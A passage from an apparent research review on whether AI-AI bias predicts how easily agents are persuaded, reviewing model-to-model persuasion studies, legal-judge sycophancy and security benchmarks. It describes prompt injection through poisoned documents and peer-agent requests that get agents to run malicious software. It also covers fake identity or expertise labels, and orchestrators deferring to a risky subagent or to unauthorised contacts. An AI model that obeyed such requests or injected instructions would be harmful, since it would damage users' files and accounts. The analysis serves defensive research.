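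In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave the tested models opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their original answer. When they did so on the reading questions, they moved towards the human 91% of the time if the human was an expert. If the human was a friend, they did so 40% of the time and moved towards the other language model the remaining 60%. As a share of all reading questions, including those on which they kept their answer, they moved towards the expert on about 6.5%, and towards the other language model on about 2.5% when the human was a friend.

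The paper's title credits "human experts", but the experiment had no expert AI condition, so it can't separate the effect of being human from the effect of being an expert. The comparison with friends comes closer to isolating the effect of being human, and there being human brought no advantage. The human experts' advantage therefore probably came mostly from the word "expert".

Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far these messages shifted Llama 3.3's log-odds on the reading questions. When a wrong answer was attributed to nine language models, the log-odds moved towards it by 3.70 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 40. The shift was 7.97 for nine experts and 2.31 for nine friends. Shifts of this size changed relatively few answers because the model was usually very confident to begin with. A defender agent might be similarly confident about refusing.

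### Agents that sort others into groups

A label can also show an agent which side someone is on. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people favour members of their own group even though the groups are arbitrary. They randomly divided 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, each playing a pupil at the same school, into two groups. Each agent then shared out points between two other participants by picking one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 was neutral, and lower columns gave more to the agent's own group and less to the other. In one version, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while column 4 gave 15 to the agent's own group and 9 to the other.

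In a second condition, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was human, although no humans took part. The table gives the average column chosen when one recipient came from each group.

| What the other group lost as the agent's own group gained | Other group are agents | Other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| About twice as much | 4.67 | 6.73 |
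| The same amount | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half as much | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the averages stayed near column 7 in both conditions. The agents therefore favoured their own group over another group of agents, most strongly when this disadvantaged the other group least. They did not favour their own group over one they believed was human. When the researchers altered the agents' stored information to make them doubt that the other group was human, the bias returned.

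Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only while an agent believes it is dealing with a human. The agents also discriminated against other AIs, and the humans in the last condition lost out because the agents took them for simulated participants. The experiment therefore shows loyalty to a group and some protection for humans, but no sign of a general loyalty to AI, although Wang and colleagues present the danger as agents siding with AI against people. All the results come from one small model that was already old in 2026, and the stakes were imaginary points.

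### What an attacker gains by hiding, stating or faking its identity

These experiments are compatible with the choice experiments because prose and labels can push a model in opposite directions. Popov found this in current models too. With a neutral filename, Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from its own model family 0.55 points higher than the writer's general level and Gemini's own severity would predict, but it took off about 0.13 points when the filename named an AI instead of a person. Not every model showed this pattern, since Sonnet marked its own family's texts down. Self-preference is narrower than AI-AI bias, but Gemini's results likewise combine a preference for certain prose with lower scores for texts labeled as coming from an AI.

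AI-AI bias is most relevant when an attacker hides that it is an AI, because it keeps whatever advantage AI prose gives and avoids the discount on messages labelled as AI-written. Models that recognise AI prose might apply the discount anyway, but Popov's results suggest that recognition doesn't cancel a stated label. All 90 texts in his second experiment were AI-written, and those with human names in their filenames still got slightly higher marks. However, a name in a filename is a weak claim about who wrote the text.

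An attacker that openly stated it was an AI would be much less persuasive in a close literary choice, but only slightly less persuasive in the rating experiments. On the yes-or-no questions, it would be no less persuasive than if it claimed to be a friend. The effect of the AI label also varies between models. In the first literary experiment, the label's standardized effect was nearly four times as large for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for Llama 4 Maverick. Two defenders with the same AI-AI bias could therefore respond quite differently to the same message from an attacker that admits to being an AI.

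An attacker that posed as a human would avoid the discount applied to AI sources, but that discount is usually small. On this evidence, faking expertise looks far more effective. An attacker could also claim to be the same model as the defender. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that all ten judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated text labelled as their own above text labelled as another model's. Popov found a clear advantage of this kind only in Argon, at 0.16 points.

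All these labels affect how much a model believes a source, but a deployed agent also has to decide whom to obey. An expert on banking has no authority over a bank's agent, whereas a message that claims to come from the user or the operator claims that authority. A false claim of authority might sway an agent much more than any label in these experiments, for reasons unrelated to a preference for humans. It is also closer to what security researchers test when they fake identity labels in delegated work.

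No published study seems to have varied the actual writer, the stated source and the harm of complying together. Abolghasemi and colleagues and Haverals and Martin varied the first two, but their models were citing documents and judging style. Germani and Spitale used only AI-written statements, and Bajaj and Tiganj used no message text beyond a reported answer. The effect of AI-written prose in shopping tasks can't simply be added to the effect of an AI label in literary criticism, because both effects change with the task. It is therefore unknown whether an attacker that identifies itself as an AI would be more or less persuasive to a defender agent than a human sending the same request.

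## Experiments in which one model tries to persuade another

The choice experiments don't test the second premise, that the preference for model-written text extends from descriptions to requests and arguments. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a persuader model argues for a false or contested claim, and a listener model answers a question about the claim before and after reading the argument.

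Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, define persuasion success as the rate at which the listener ends up giving the persuader's answer. For a persuader *p*, a listener *l* and *N* questions,

$$S_{pl} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,l \text{ gives } p\text{'s answer to question } i \text{ after reading } p\text{'s message}\,\right]$$

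where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The listener's resistance is $1 - S_{pl}$.

Resistance on this definition depends on both the persuader and the listener. Ju and colleagues had four models argue for false facts and listen to one another. GPT-4o was by far the most resistant listener. Falcon 3 was the best persuader against itself and Qwen 2.5, but Qwen did better against GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so no single ranking of persuaders held for every listener. Which tactic worked also depended on the false claim. When GPT-4o argued with itself, an appeal to invented scholarly authority convinced it that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris (it was Munich), but not that a British artists' society had adopted Thai as its language. Piling up weak arguments failed on the Roth claim but worked on the one about the artists' society.

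A listener can also abandon its answer without adopting the persuader's. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts separately how often the listener keeps its original answer and how often it switches to a third answer or gives none. For questions with a correct answer, the paper uses only those the listener got right on its own, which keeps most ordinary mistakes out of the persuasion rate.

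### Visible reasoning and sheer length

Zhao and colleagues had seven models try to persuade one another on almost 10,000 multiple-choice exam questions and 1,000 contested claims. Three of the models can run with or without reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, so there were ten versions in total. On the exam questions, the persuader had to argue for a wrong answer as if it were true.

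Persuasion on the exam questions rose by 21 points on average when listeners could see the persuader's reasoning as well as its argument. Turning on the listeners' own reasoning lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether visible reasoning persuades because it makes a better case. They used one pair of small models, with Hunyuan 7B as the persuader and Qwen 2.5 7B as the listener, and replaced the reasoning with other material.

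| What accompanied the argument | Listener adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own working | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's working on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding alone added 16 points, compared with 19.5 for the real working. Padding has no prose style, so a preference for model-written prose can't explain its effect, although the real working may have persuaded the listener in some other way. The bottom row is also evidence against the idea that model prose is persuasive in itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the working in that row, and adding it made the argument less effective. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning.

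Lengthening the padding from 20 to 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) raised the persuasion rate from 47.0% to 67.8%. Stating the conclusion once among padding gave a higher rate, about 73%, at a total length of only 362 tokens. Repeating the conclusion more times made almost no difference.

These rates probably overstate how easily nonsense would sway a current agent. Both models were small, and the listener had to reply with a single letter. Also, the correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two, the rates changed, though the pattern across models held.

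### Arguments passed along a chain

A defender agent may hear a claim from a peer agent that has already been persuaded. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having each persuaded agent argue the point to the next. On exam questions, the argument usually became less persuasive as it was passed along. Qwen3 32B persuaded Hunyuan 54.2% of the time directly, but only 19.6% when the argument went through Llama 3 8B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the middle agent accepted the conclusion but could not reproduce the reasoning behind it.

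Arguments for contested claims sometimes became more persuasive when passed through intermediaries. With DeepSeek-R1 as the final listener, the persuasion rate was 10.9% for a direct argument, 23.5% with one intermediary, 31.7% with two and 21.2% with three. Swapping the order of the two intermediaries lowered the rate from 31.7% to 22.2%. On exam questions, the rate stayed between 5.7% and 10.0% throughout.

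The increase might come from intermediaries restating the argument in a style closer to the final listener's own, as Zhao and colleagues propose. That would be the kind of prose effect the second premise requires. But the intermediaries wrote new arguments, so content changed along with style, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Whether a changed opinion changes behaviour

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked whether persuasion lasts and whether it affects what an agent does next. In their test of opinions, a model chose a side on each of 56 contested topics, read an argument for the other side and chose again. It then answered eight unrelated questions and chose a third time. The table shows how often the model changed sides and was still on the new side at the end. "Anchoring" means opening with a demanding position and then offering a milder one.

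| Tactic | GPT-4.1 nano | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 32.7% | 86.7% |
| Logical argument | 63.3% | 42.3% | 71.9% |
| Appeal to authority | 69.4% | 43.9% | 75.0% |
| Evidence | 68.4% | 45.9% | 80.6% |
| Urgency | 66.3% | 41.8% | 65.8% |
| Anchoring | 65.3% | 43.4% | 67.9% |

Authority and evidence had the most lasting effect on GPT and Mistral, but tactics differed less in their effect than models did. Llama was the easiest to persuade by raw rate but the hardest by gain over the condition with no tactic, because every tactic made a lasting change less likely. Anyone claiming that bias predicts "persuadability" therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

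Jeong and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 nano a persuasive or neutral conversation, followed by a coding or web research task on an unrelated topic. In both cases, the agent had to commit to a position. After the persuasive conversation, web research took 56% longer and covered 16% more sites, while coding took about half as long.

They call this persuasion propagation, but the name may claim too much. They also ran the tasks with no conversation beforehand:

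| Average time | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

The neutral conversation changed the agent's usual behaviour more than the persuasive one did. Web activity also rose after a persuasive conversation whether or not the agent had changed its opinion. A belief could still affect behaviour when it was specified immediately before the task. In a separate test, agents assigned belief in a claim made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents assigned disbelief.

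How often an agent changed its opinion did not reliably predict how much its later behaviour shifted on any measure. Jeong and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the two are unrelated, since they tested one main model on five tasks of each kind. None of the tasks involved harm. Still, the result is another reason to measure predictive validity instead of assuming it.

### Judges that hear one side or both

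In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models as judges of legal disputes. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the real judges. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, most of them the same model at different reasoning settings, then decided the cases.

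With no agreed right answer, Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability by how far the choice of advocate affected the outcome. If two advocates win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of *n* trials against each other, arguing sides assigned at random, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

$$\frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

The score is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. Some of that gap is due to chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score around 0.04, because the formula counts deviations from an even split in either direction.

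A low score can mean that the judge holds to its own view or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but it changed 58% of its decisions when the researchers reversed the order of the parties, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Suttle and Lillis therefore ran a one-sided version, in which each judge first decided a case without arguments and then read an argument for the opposite outcome. The judge's earlier decision was still in the conversation in one condition but not in the other.

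| Judge | Average win rate of the stronger advocate | Changed its decision, case seen afresh | Changed its decision, earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 60% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 69% | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 70% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% | 77% |

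The one-sided version is closer to an attack, since an attacker would not include the case for refusing. GPT-5 nano appears as steady as the large models when given arguments for both sides, but an argument for only one side is usually enough to change its decision. Claude is slightly harder to persuade than GPT-5.1 when the prompt doesn't include the model's earlier answer, but five times as likely as GPT-5.1 to change its answer when the prompt does. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A single bias score for each model could match only one of these two rankings of Claude and GPT-5.1.

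Changing a decision here isn't a security failure, because the questions were hard enough to divide appeal judges and a good judge should sometimes be persuaded by a good argument.

### The missing human-written arguments

Models wrote every argument in these four studies. None of the studies gave the same listener human-written and AI-written arguments for the same claim, so none measured a prose effect. Measuring AI-AI bias in persuasion would also take human listeners. With A and H for AI and human writers, and *m* and *h* for model and human listeners, it would be

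$$(S_{Am} - S_{Hm}) - (S_{Ah} - S_{Hh})$$

The four studies measured only $S_{Am}$. Suppose AI-written arguments persuade a model 60% of the time. If human-written arguments would also persuade it 60% of the time, the model is easily persuaded by anyone. If they would persuade it only 40% of the time, but people show the same 20-point gap, the AI simply argues better. The result would count as AI-AI bias only if the gap were smaller for people. So a model can be easily persuaded without being biased, and a model that resists nearly every argument can still be more open to AI-written arguments than to human-written ones.

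Other experiments cover parts of this comparison. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested AI-written persuasion about environmental behaviour on people and on models simulating people, and the simulated participants shifted more. This compares $S_{Am}$ with $S_{Ah}$ but includes no human persuader. The models may also have been predicting how a person would react.

Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, as did the model judges. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so model judges may respond to features that people don't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, and every argument they read was AI-written. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), model judges also ranked the sources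 of debate speeches differently from human judges. They gave lower scores overall, so these results aren't evidence that models are generally too generous to arguments.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) comes closest to comparing writers while holding the listener fixed. When a passage written by a model conflicted with one retrieved by a search program, the models tended to follow the model-written passage, even if a different model had written it. This gives some support to the second premise, because the preference extended from descriptions to factual claims. But the models may have preferred the generated passages because text written for a question can fit it better than retrieved text. The models were also from the Llama 2 generation, and they saw both passages together, so they were still choosing between the two.

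*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies with human audiences and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI-written and human-written arguments. Results varied widely between studies, so researchers also can't assume that people would find the two equally persuasive.

For now, the second premise has weak support for factual claims and has not had a proper test for arguments or requests.

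### Capability, reasoning, length and topic

Other properties of a model already predict persuadability to some extent, and a bias score would need to improve on them. General capability is the best established of these. In almost all of Zhao and colleagues' pairings, weaker models were easier to persuade, while the persuader's own ability mattered much less. The one-sided legal test gave broadly the same result. Developers also publish capability scores, so they are easy to find. If weaker models also had more AI-AI bias, a bias score would correlate with persuadability, but a buyer would learn nothing new from it. Capable models can still be easy to persuade, though, as Claude was when it readily abandoned its own legal decisions.

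Reasoning is a weaker predictor. The protection that Zhao and colleagues found was modest, and in the one-sided legal test the version with more reasoning was less persuadable in only 19 of 30 comparisons. An operator can also change the reasoning setting after someone has measured the model's bias.

Message length is a possible confound here, as it was in the choice experiments, although it can't by itself explain why some defenders are easier to persuade than others, because it is a property of the message. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models wrote much longer messages than people who were paid to persuade. Among the human listeners, word count explained part of the models' advantage when the researchers considered it alone, but not once they included other features of the writing.

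Length alone doesn't explain what persuades model listeners either. Every advocate in the legal study had the same 300-word limit, and some still won far more often than others. Making more separate points within the limit helped with the Qwen judges but hurt with Gemini 3 Pro. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, that advocate beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, winning 51% to 68% of the time. Because the same model wrote both texts, the advantage came more from the content of the arguments than from the model's writing style.

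Topic also affects how easily models are persuaded. Zhao and colleagues found models easier to persuade on contested claims than on exam questions, probably because the contested claims had no known answer. Yet in the legal study, the choice of advocate made more difference in American cases than in Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, although models probably know American law better. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that the judges were responding to legal substance. Knowing a subject may protect a model from false claims and also help it recognise good arguments.

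A defender agent has to answer both kinds of question. It might have to decide whether a caller has passed an identity check, which has a definite answer, and whether the caller's circumstances justify an exception, which usually doesn't. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the agent would be easier to persuade about the exception than about the identity check, whatever its score on a shopping test.

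## Security tests in which an agent receives harmful requests from another agent

In the persuasion experiments, a listener that changed its answer harmed nobody. In security tests, complying harms the user, so these tests bear on the third premise, that the preference for model-written text holds even when complying does harm. One of them seems to support the whole inference. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested would run malicious software when a peer agent asked it to, including models that had refused the same commands from other sources.

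The researchers built agents that could run commands on a computer and tested them with 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The malicious commands reached the agent in one of three ways. In direct injection, they were in the user's own message. In poisoned retrieval, they were hidden in a document that the agent looked up to answer an innocent question. In the peer condition, a first agent read the poisoned document but could not run commands, so it passed the request to a second agent that could.

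| Route | Models that ran the software at least once |
|---|---|
| Direct injection | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned retrieval | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from a peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

A later survey quotes different figures for this study, giving 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4% for the same three routes. These percentages match 7, 9 and 14 models out of 17, so they probably come from an earlier version, while the table uses the version with 18 models. The peer route has the highest percentage in both sets of figures, but the order of direct injection and poisoned retrieval is reversed.

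These percentages are shares of models found vulnerable, not attack success rates. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts on each model, with up to three runs of each, and called the model vulnerable if any run succeeded. A model that gave in 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of being called vulnerable after 18 independent runs. Still, the extra tries don't explain why peer requests worked on the most models. The most effective single prompt for peer requests worked on all 18 models, while the most effective one for poisoned retrieval worked on 14.

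### What changes along with the sender

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as trustworthy. They argue that because the agents had the same internal structure in all three conditions, only trust between agents could explain the difference. But at least three other things also changed between the conditions.

| | Direct injection | Poisoned retrieval | Peer request |
|---|---|---|---|
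| Who sends the commands | The user | Whoever altered the document | Another AI agent |
| What the agent is there to do | Help the user | Answer the user's question | Carry out its caller's instructions |
| How the commands arrive | As a user's message | As text in a document | As an assigned task |
| Manipulative wording | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent's job is probably the most important of these. In the peer condition, the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions and return the result, so the first agent was the closest thing it had to a user. A second agent that obeys the first in such a system is doing what its developers set it up to do, and it might have obeyed a human just as readily.

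The wording also matters. In the first two conditions, the researchers surrounded the commands with text meant to pressure the model into complying, whereas the first agent passed on the commands without it. Lupinacci and colleagues find this alarming because it means nobody has to manipulate the second agent. However, pressure can also reveal an attack. The models that resisted did so because they recognised malicious intent, and a bare command from a supervisor has fewer signs of it.

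In a follow-up test, Lupinacci and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a much narrower tool, meant only for checking a network connection. Direct injection and poisoned retrieval still worked on all three models, but the peer request failed on all three. The second agent picked out the part of the request that its tool needed and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the peer request worked again. If these models had simply trusted AI senders more than other sources, the peer request should have kept its advantage with any tool.

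Even without these confounds, the result could not support claim (b), that models with a larger bias are more vulnerable, because all 18 models were equally vulnerable to peer requests on this measure. The models differed slightly on the poisoned documents, which Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted and the other 15 didn't. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had almost the same bias in the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues, yet GPT-4o ran the software from the poisoned document and Llama 3.3 didn't. Two models are too few to test the claim, but nobody seems to have both measurements for more.

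### One risky subagent among four

A defender agent often has more than one source of advice, and it should notice when they disagree. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark that tests this. An orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among others, can use four subagents. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a private goal that puts the user at risk. The orchestrator can't inspect or change the user's files itself, so any harm must come through a subagent it has authorised.

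The 1,890 tasks come from 30 scenarios, each with a specific danger such as a malicious add-on or a web page with planted instructions. The risky subagent may ignore the danger, actively pursue the attack, or try to win control of important work by sounding confident. Some tasks let the orchestrator consult as few subagents as it likes, and others require it to consult two or all four. Mao and colleagues also varied whether the orchestrator saw each subagent's model, price tier, model family or none of these, and whether the information it saw was true.

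The benchmark covered eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Some ran under more than one harness (the software that gives an agent its tools and carries its messages), for a total of 16 systems. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 met the benchmark's requirements.

The headline measure is captured authority, the rate at which the orchestrator goes along with the risky subagent despite evidence against it:

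$$C = \frac{\text{runs in which the orchestrator acts on the risky response anyway}}{\text{runs in which other evidence contradicts the risky response}}$$

The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100% across the 16 systems, with an unweighted average of 72.0%. It counts only runs in which something contradicted the risky subagent, so the average does not mean that the subagent took over in nearly three quarters of all runs. Many runs were excluded. When orchestrators chose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response. When they had to consult all four, 48.8% still produced none.

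Adopting unsafe advice also doesn't always lead to damage. Orchestrators that adopted an unsafe recommendation carried out the dangerous action in 42.6% of tasks, and those that didn't adopt one still carried it out in 12.2%. Consulting all four subagents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but risk spread through the system only 5 points less often. The extra subagents didn't always object, and evidence supporting the risky response also became more common, rising from 39.0% to 64.5%.

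When a contradiction did arrive, risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator had consulted all four subagents and corrected itself before the first action. If it corrected itself afterwards, risk spread in 56.5%. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. An attacker may therefore need to persuade a defender only briefly. An agent that acted first and reconsidered later would not count as persuaded in the persuasion experiments, which required the listener's final answer to be wrong.

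#### False labels

Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed, a difference of almost 49 percentage points. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones, a difference of about 7 points. False labels seem to increase the chance that an orchestrator obtains the risky response more than the chance that the system acts on it.

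The labels may not explain all of the difference. Mao and colleagues attribute it to them because a task can change what a subagent displays without changing the model behind it. But the benchmark also uses four different line-ups of models behind the labels, and it has too few tasks to test every combination of the other settings with each line-up. Seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three consultation rules make 63 combinations, so four line-ups would require 252 tasks per scenario, and the benchmark has 63. In the paper's before-and-after examples, the line-up changes together with the label. In one of them, the risky subagent also moves from last on the list to first, which could matter to models that tend to pick whatever comes first.

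These labels also differ from those in the experiments on judgment, which named a source as human or AI. Here the orchestrator chooses between subagents that are all labelled as AIs. When the subagents came from different families, the one from the orchestrator's own family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would have given it. That looks more like self-preference than AI-AI bias, though the orchestrator may not have recognised a familiar style, since it could often tell from the labels which subagent belonged to its family.

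Orchestrators preferred to delegate to subagents from their own family but gave less weight to their corrections. When a same-family subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still preferred that response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family.

No human advised the orchestrator in TrustFork, so we can't tell from the 72.0% figure whether an orchestrator would have overruled a human contractor who gave the same bad advice. The experiment also didn't vary whether a person or a model wrote the advice, so it doesn't measure a prose effect.

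### A worked example of prediction

TrustFork is still useful here because it gives several scores for each of its 16 systems, including two that someone might use to predict harm. One is captured authority. The other is identity-authority severity, a rating of how far the orchestrator gave subagents work, checking duties or control that the evidence didn't support. The outcome to predict is terminal harm, a rating of how unsafe the final state of the user's files was. The last two run from 0 to 100, and higher is worse. Here are the scores of the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness:

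| Orchestrator | Captured authority | Identity-authority severity | Terminal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 4.5 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.1% | 7.3 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 5.3 | 13.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 4.9 | 17.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 17.0 | 34.3 |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% | 4.7 | 17.6 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 18.9 | 31.3 |

The two Kimi models have the highest captured authority and the lowest harm. Mao and colleagues point this out and warn that a low harm score doesn't prove that control was in the right hands. They don't report how well either score predicts harm across all 16 systems, but their results are enough to calculate it. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 for none and −1 for a perfect inverse one:

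$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

With terminal harm as *y*, arithmetic on the published scores gives

$$r_{\text{captured authority}} = \frac{315.7}{\sqrt{3980 \times 1289}} \approx 0.14 \qquad r_{\text{severity}} = \frac{1085.7}{\sqrt{1081 \times 1289}} \approx 0.92$$

A direct measure of whether an orchestrator sticks with a bad adviser barely predicts how much harm its system causes, but another measure of misplaced trust from the same runs predicts it very well.

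The correlation of 0.14 between captured authority and harm is a reason to doubt that a shopping test can predict security. Captured authority is measured on the same models doing the same tasks, and it seems far closer to harm than a preference between two product descriptions does. But the correlation may be weak partly because of noise. Authority persisted after contradiction in 760 of the benchmark's runs, an average of fewer than 50 per system, so some of the rates may rest on a few dozen cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.38 to 0.59, and it may be too narrow because it treats the 16 systems as independent when they share eight models.

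The 0.92 appears to support prediction, but there are two reasons to doubt that it proves trust in AI peers leads to harm.

General capability may drive both scores. A weak model can misjudge its subagents and also miss the danger in a file, without the first failure causing the second. Mao and colleagues chose one frontier model and one cheaper, "efficient" model from each family. Averages calculated from the same table are about 4 on severity and 17 on harm for the frontier systems, and about 15 and 30 for the efficient ones. The two weakest performers, GLM-4.7 and Minimax-M2.5, account for the five highest scores on both measures. The correlation falls to 0.55 without those five systems, and to 0.24 without GPT-5.6 Luna under OpenCode as well.

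Security awareness failure, which rates how far an agent missed the risk, correlates with harm at 0.95. That is slightly stronger than the correlation for severity, the score for trusting the wrong subagent. The two scores also correlate with each other at 0.95, and 16 systems are too few to separate them well.

The second reason is that both ratings come from the same runs and the same judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, read each run's record and final state, then rated both the orchestrator's use of authority and the outcome. If it saw ruined files at the end, it might well have rated the earlier delegation more harshly. The definitions also overlap, because an orchestrator gets a high severity rating when it lets the risky response govern what the system does, which is also how harm usually happens. Mao and colleagues checked the judge against human experts on 96 runs and found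 fairly good agreement on both ratings. But the experts used the same scale on the same runs, so the same overlap could have affected their ratings.

This is closer to describing the same event twice than to forecasting. A fair test of predictive validity would measure severity on one set of tasks and harm on another. A bias score from a shopping test would at least meet that requirement, because it doesn't include the outcome it is supposed to predict.

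### What three defences changed

Mao and colleagues also tried three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first hid the identity labels. The second, attestation, kept the labels and certified that they were genuine. The third forced a check before the agent changed anything. The table shows terminal harm under each harness.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
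| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels certified | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

The paper recommends hiding the labels as the most consistent defence because it improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure. For instance, it cut security awareness failure by 6 to 9 points. But two of the four exceptions were terminal harm, which rose slightly under OpenCode and Pi. Those rises are small enough to be noise, but terminal harm is the outcome users care about most, and it did not clearly improve.

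Certifying the labels did worse, raising harm under every harness, though the increase was large only under OpenCode. Mao and colleagues suggest that certification made the label more convincing. The result suggests that proof of identity would not solve the problem of false labels, since a genuine label shows only which model a subagent runs on, and a genuine frontier model can still have a bad goal or be given a poisoned file.

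The forced check barely affected harm. It improved most of the other measures under OpenCode and Pi but worsened six of the eight under OpenClaw. Under OpenClaw, the orchestrator could see a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks, compared with 65.6% under OpenCode, so the check often had none to use. The check also increased the time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

The defences also give a rough test of whether misplaced trust causes the harm it predicts. Across the 16 systems, each extra point of identity-authority severity goes with about one extra point of harm. If severity caused the harm, a defence that changed severity should change harm by a similar amount. Under OpenClaw, forced checking raised severity by 3.8 points but harm by 1.0. Under OpenCode, certification raised severity by 1.0 point but harm by 6.5. One model under three harnesses is limited evidence, but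 it does not support the idea that the 0.92 reflects a cause.

### Requests from people with no authority

The available evidence suggests that agents often defer to humans who have no authority to instruct them, as they do to other AIs. If a bias toward AI caused their deference to AIs, we would expect them to resist these humans more firmly than they resist AIs.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, such as email and payments. They first ran each task without hazards, then added hazards separately and together to make 3,678 variants. One hazard, called authority, is a message from someone other than the user asking for a change to the task. In their main example, the user has chosen a new password for a payment account, and a contact emails to say the agent should use a different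 one because the user's choice is too short.

They measure the cost of a hazard as the share of a model's successes in the clean world that it loses when the hazard is present. If $p_0$ is the pass rate in the clean world and $p_h$ the rate with hazard *h*, the cost is

$$1 - \frac{p_h}{p_0}$$

Agents lost an average of 42.2% of the tasks to the authority hazard, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost the most, at 73.3%. These figures aren't quite attack success rates, since an agent could fail a task for some reason other than obeying the message. Overall, agents lost more tasks to the authority hazard than to any of the other three. The middle and stronger models lost more tasks to it than to a planted instruction to do something unrelated to the task, which is the usual form of prompt injection.

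The requests that Lia and Dipta describe come from a contact, a friend and an email disguised as one from a payment company. None of these sources is presented as an AI, so an AI label can't have caused the losses, and agents can be very deferential to an unauthorised request without one. The request probably works because it sounds like part of the job. A contact who corrects a detail of the task gives the agent a plausible reason to comply, much as a caller does when it assigns work to a subagent.

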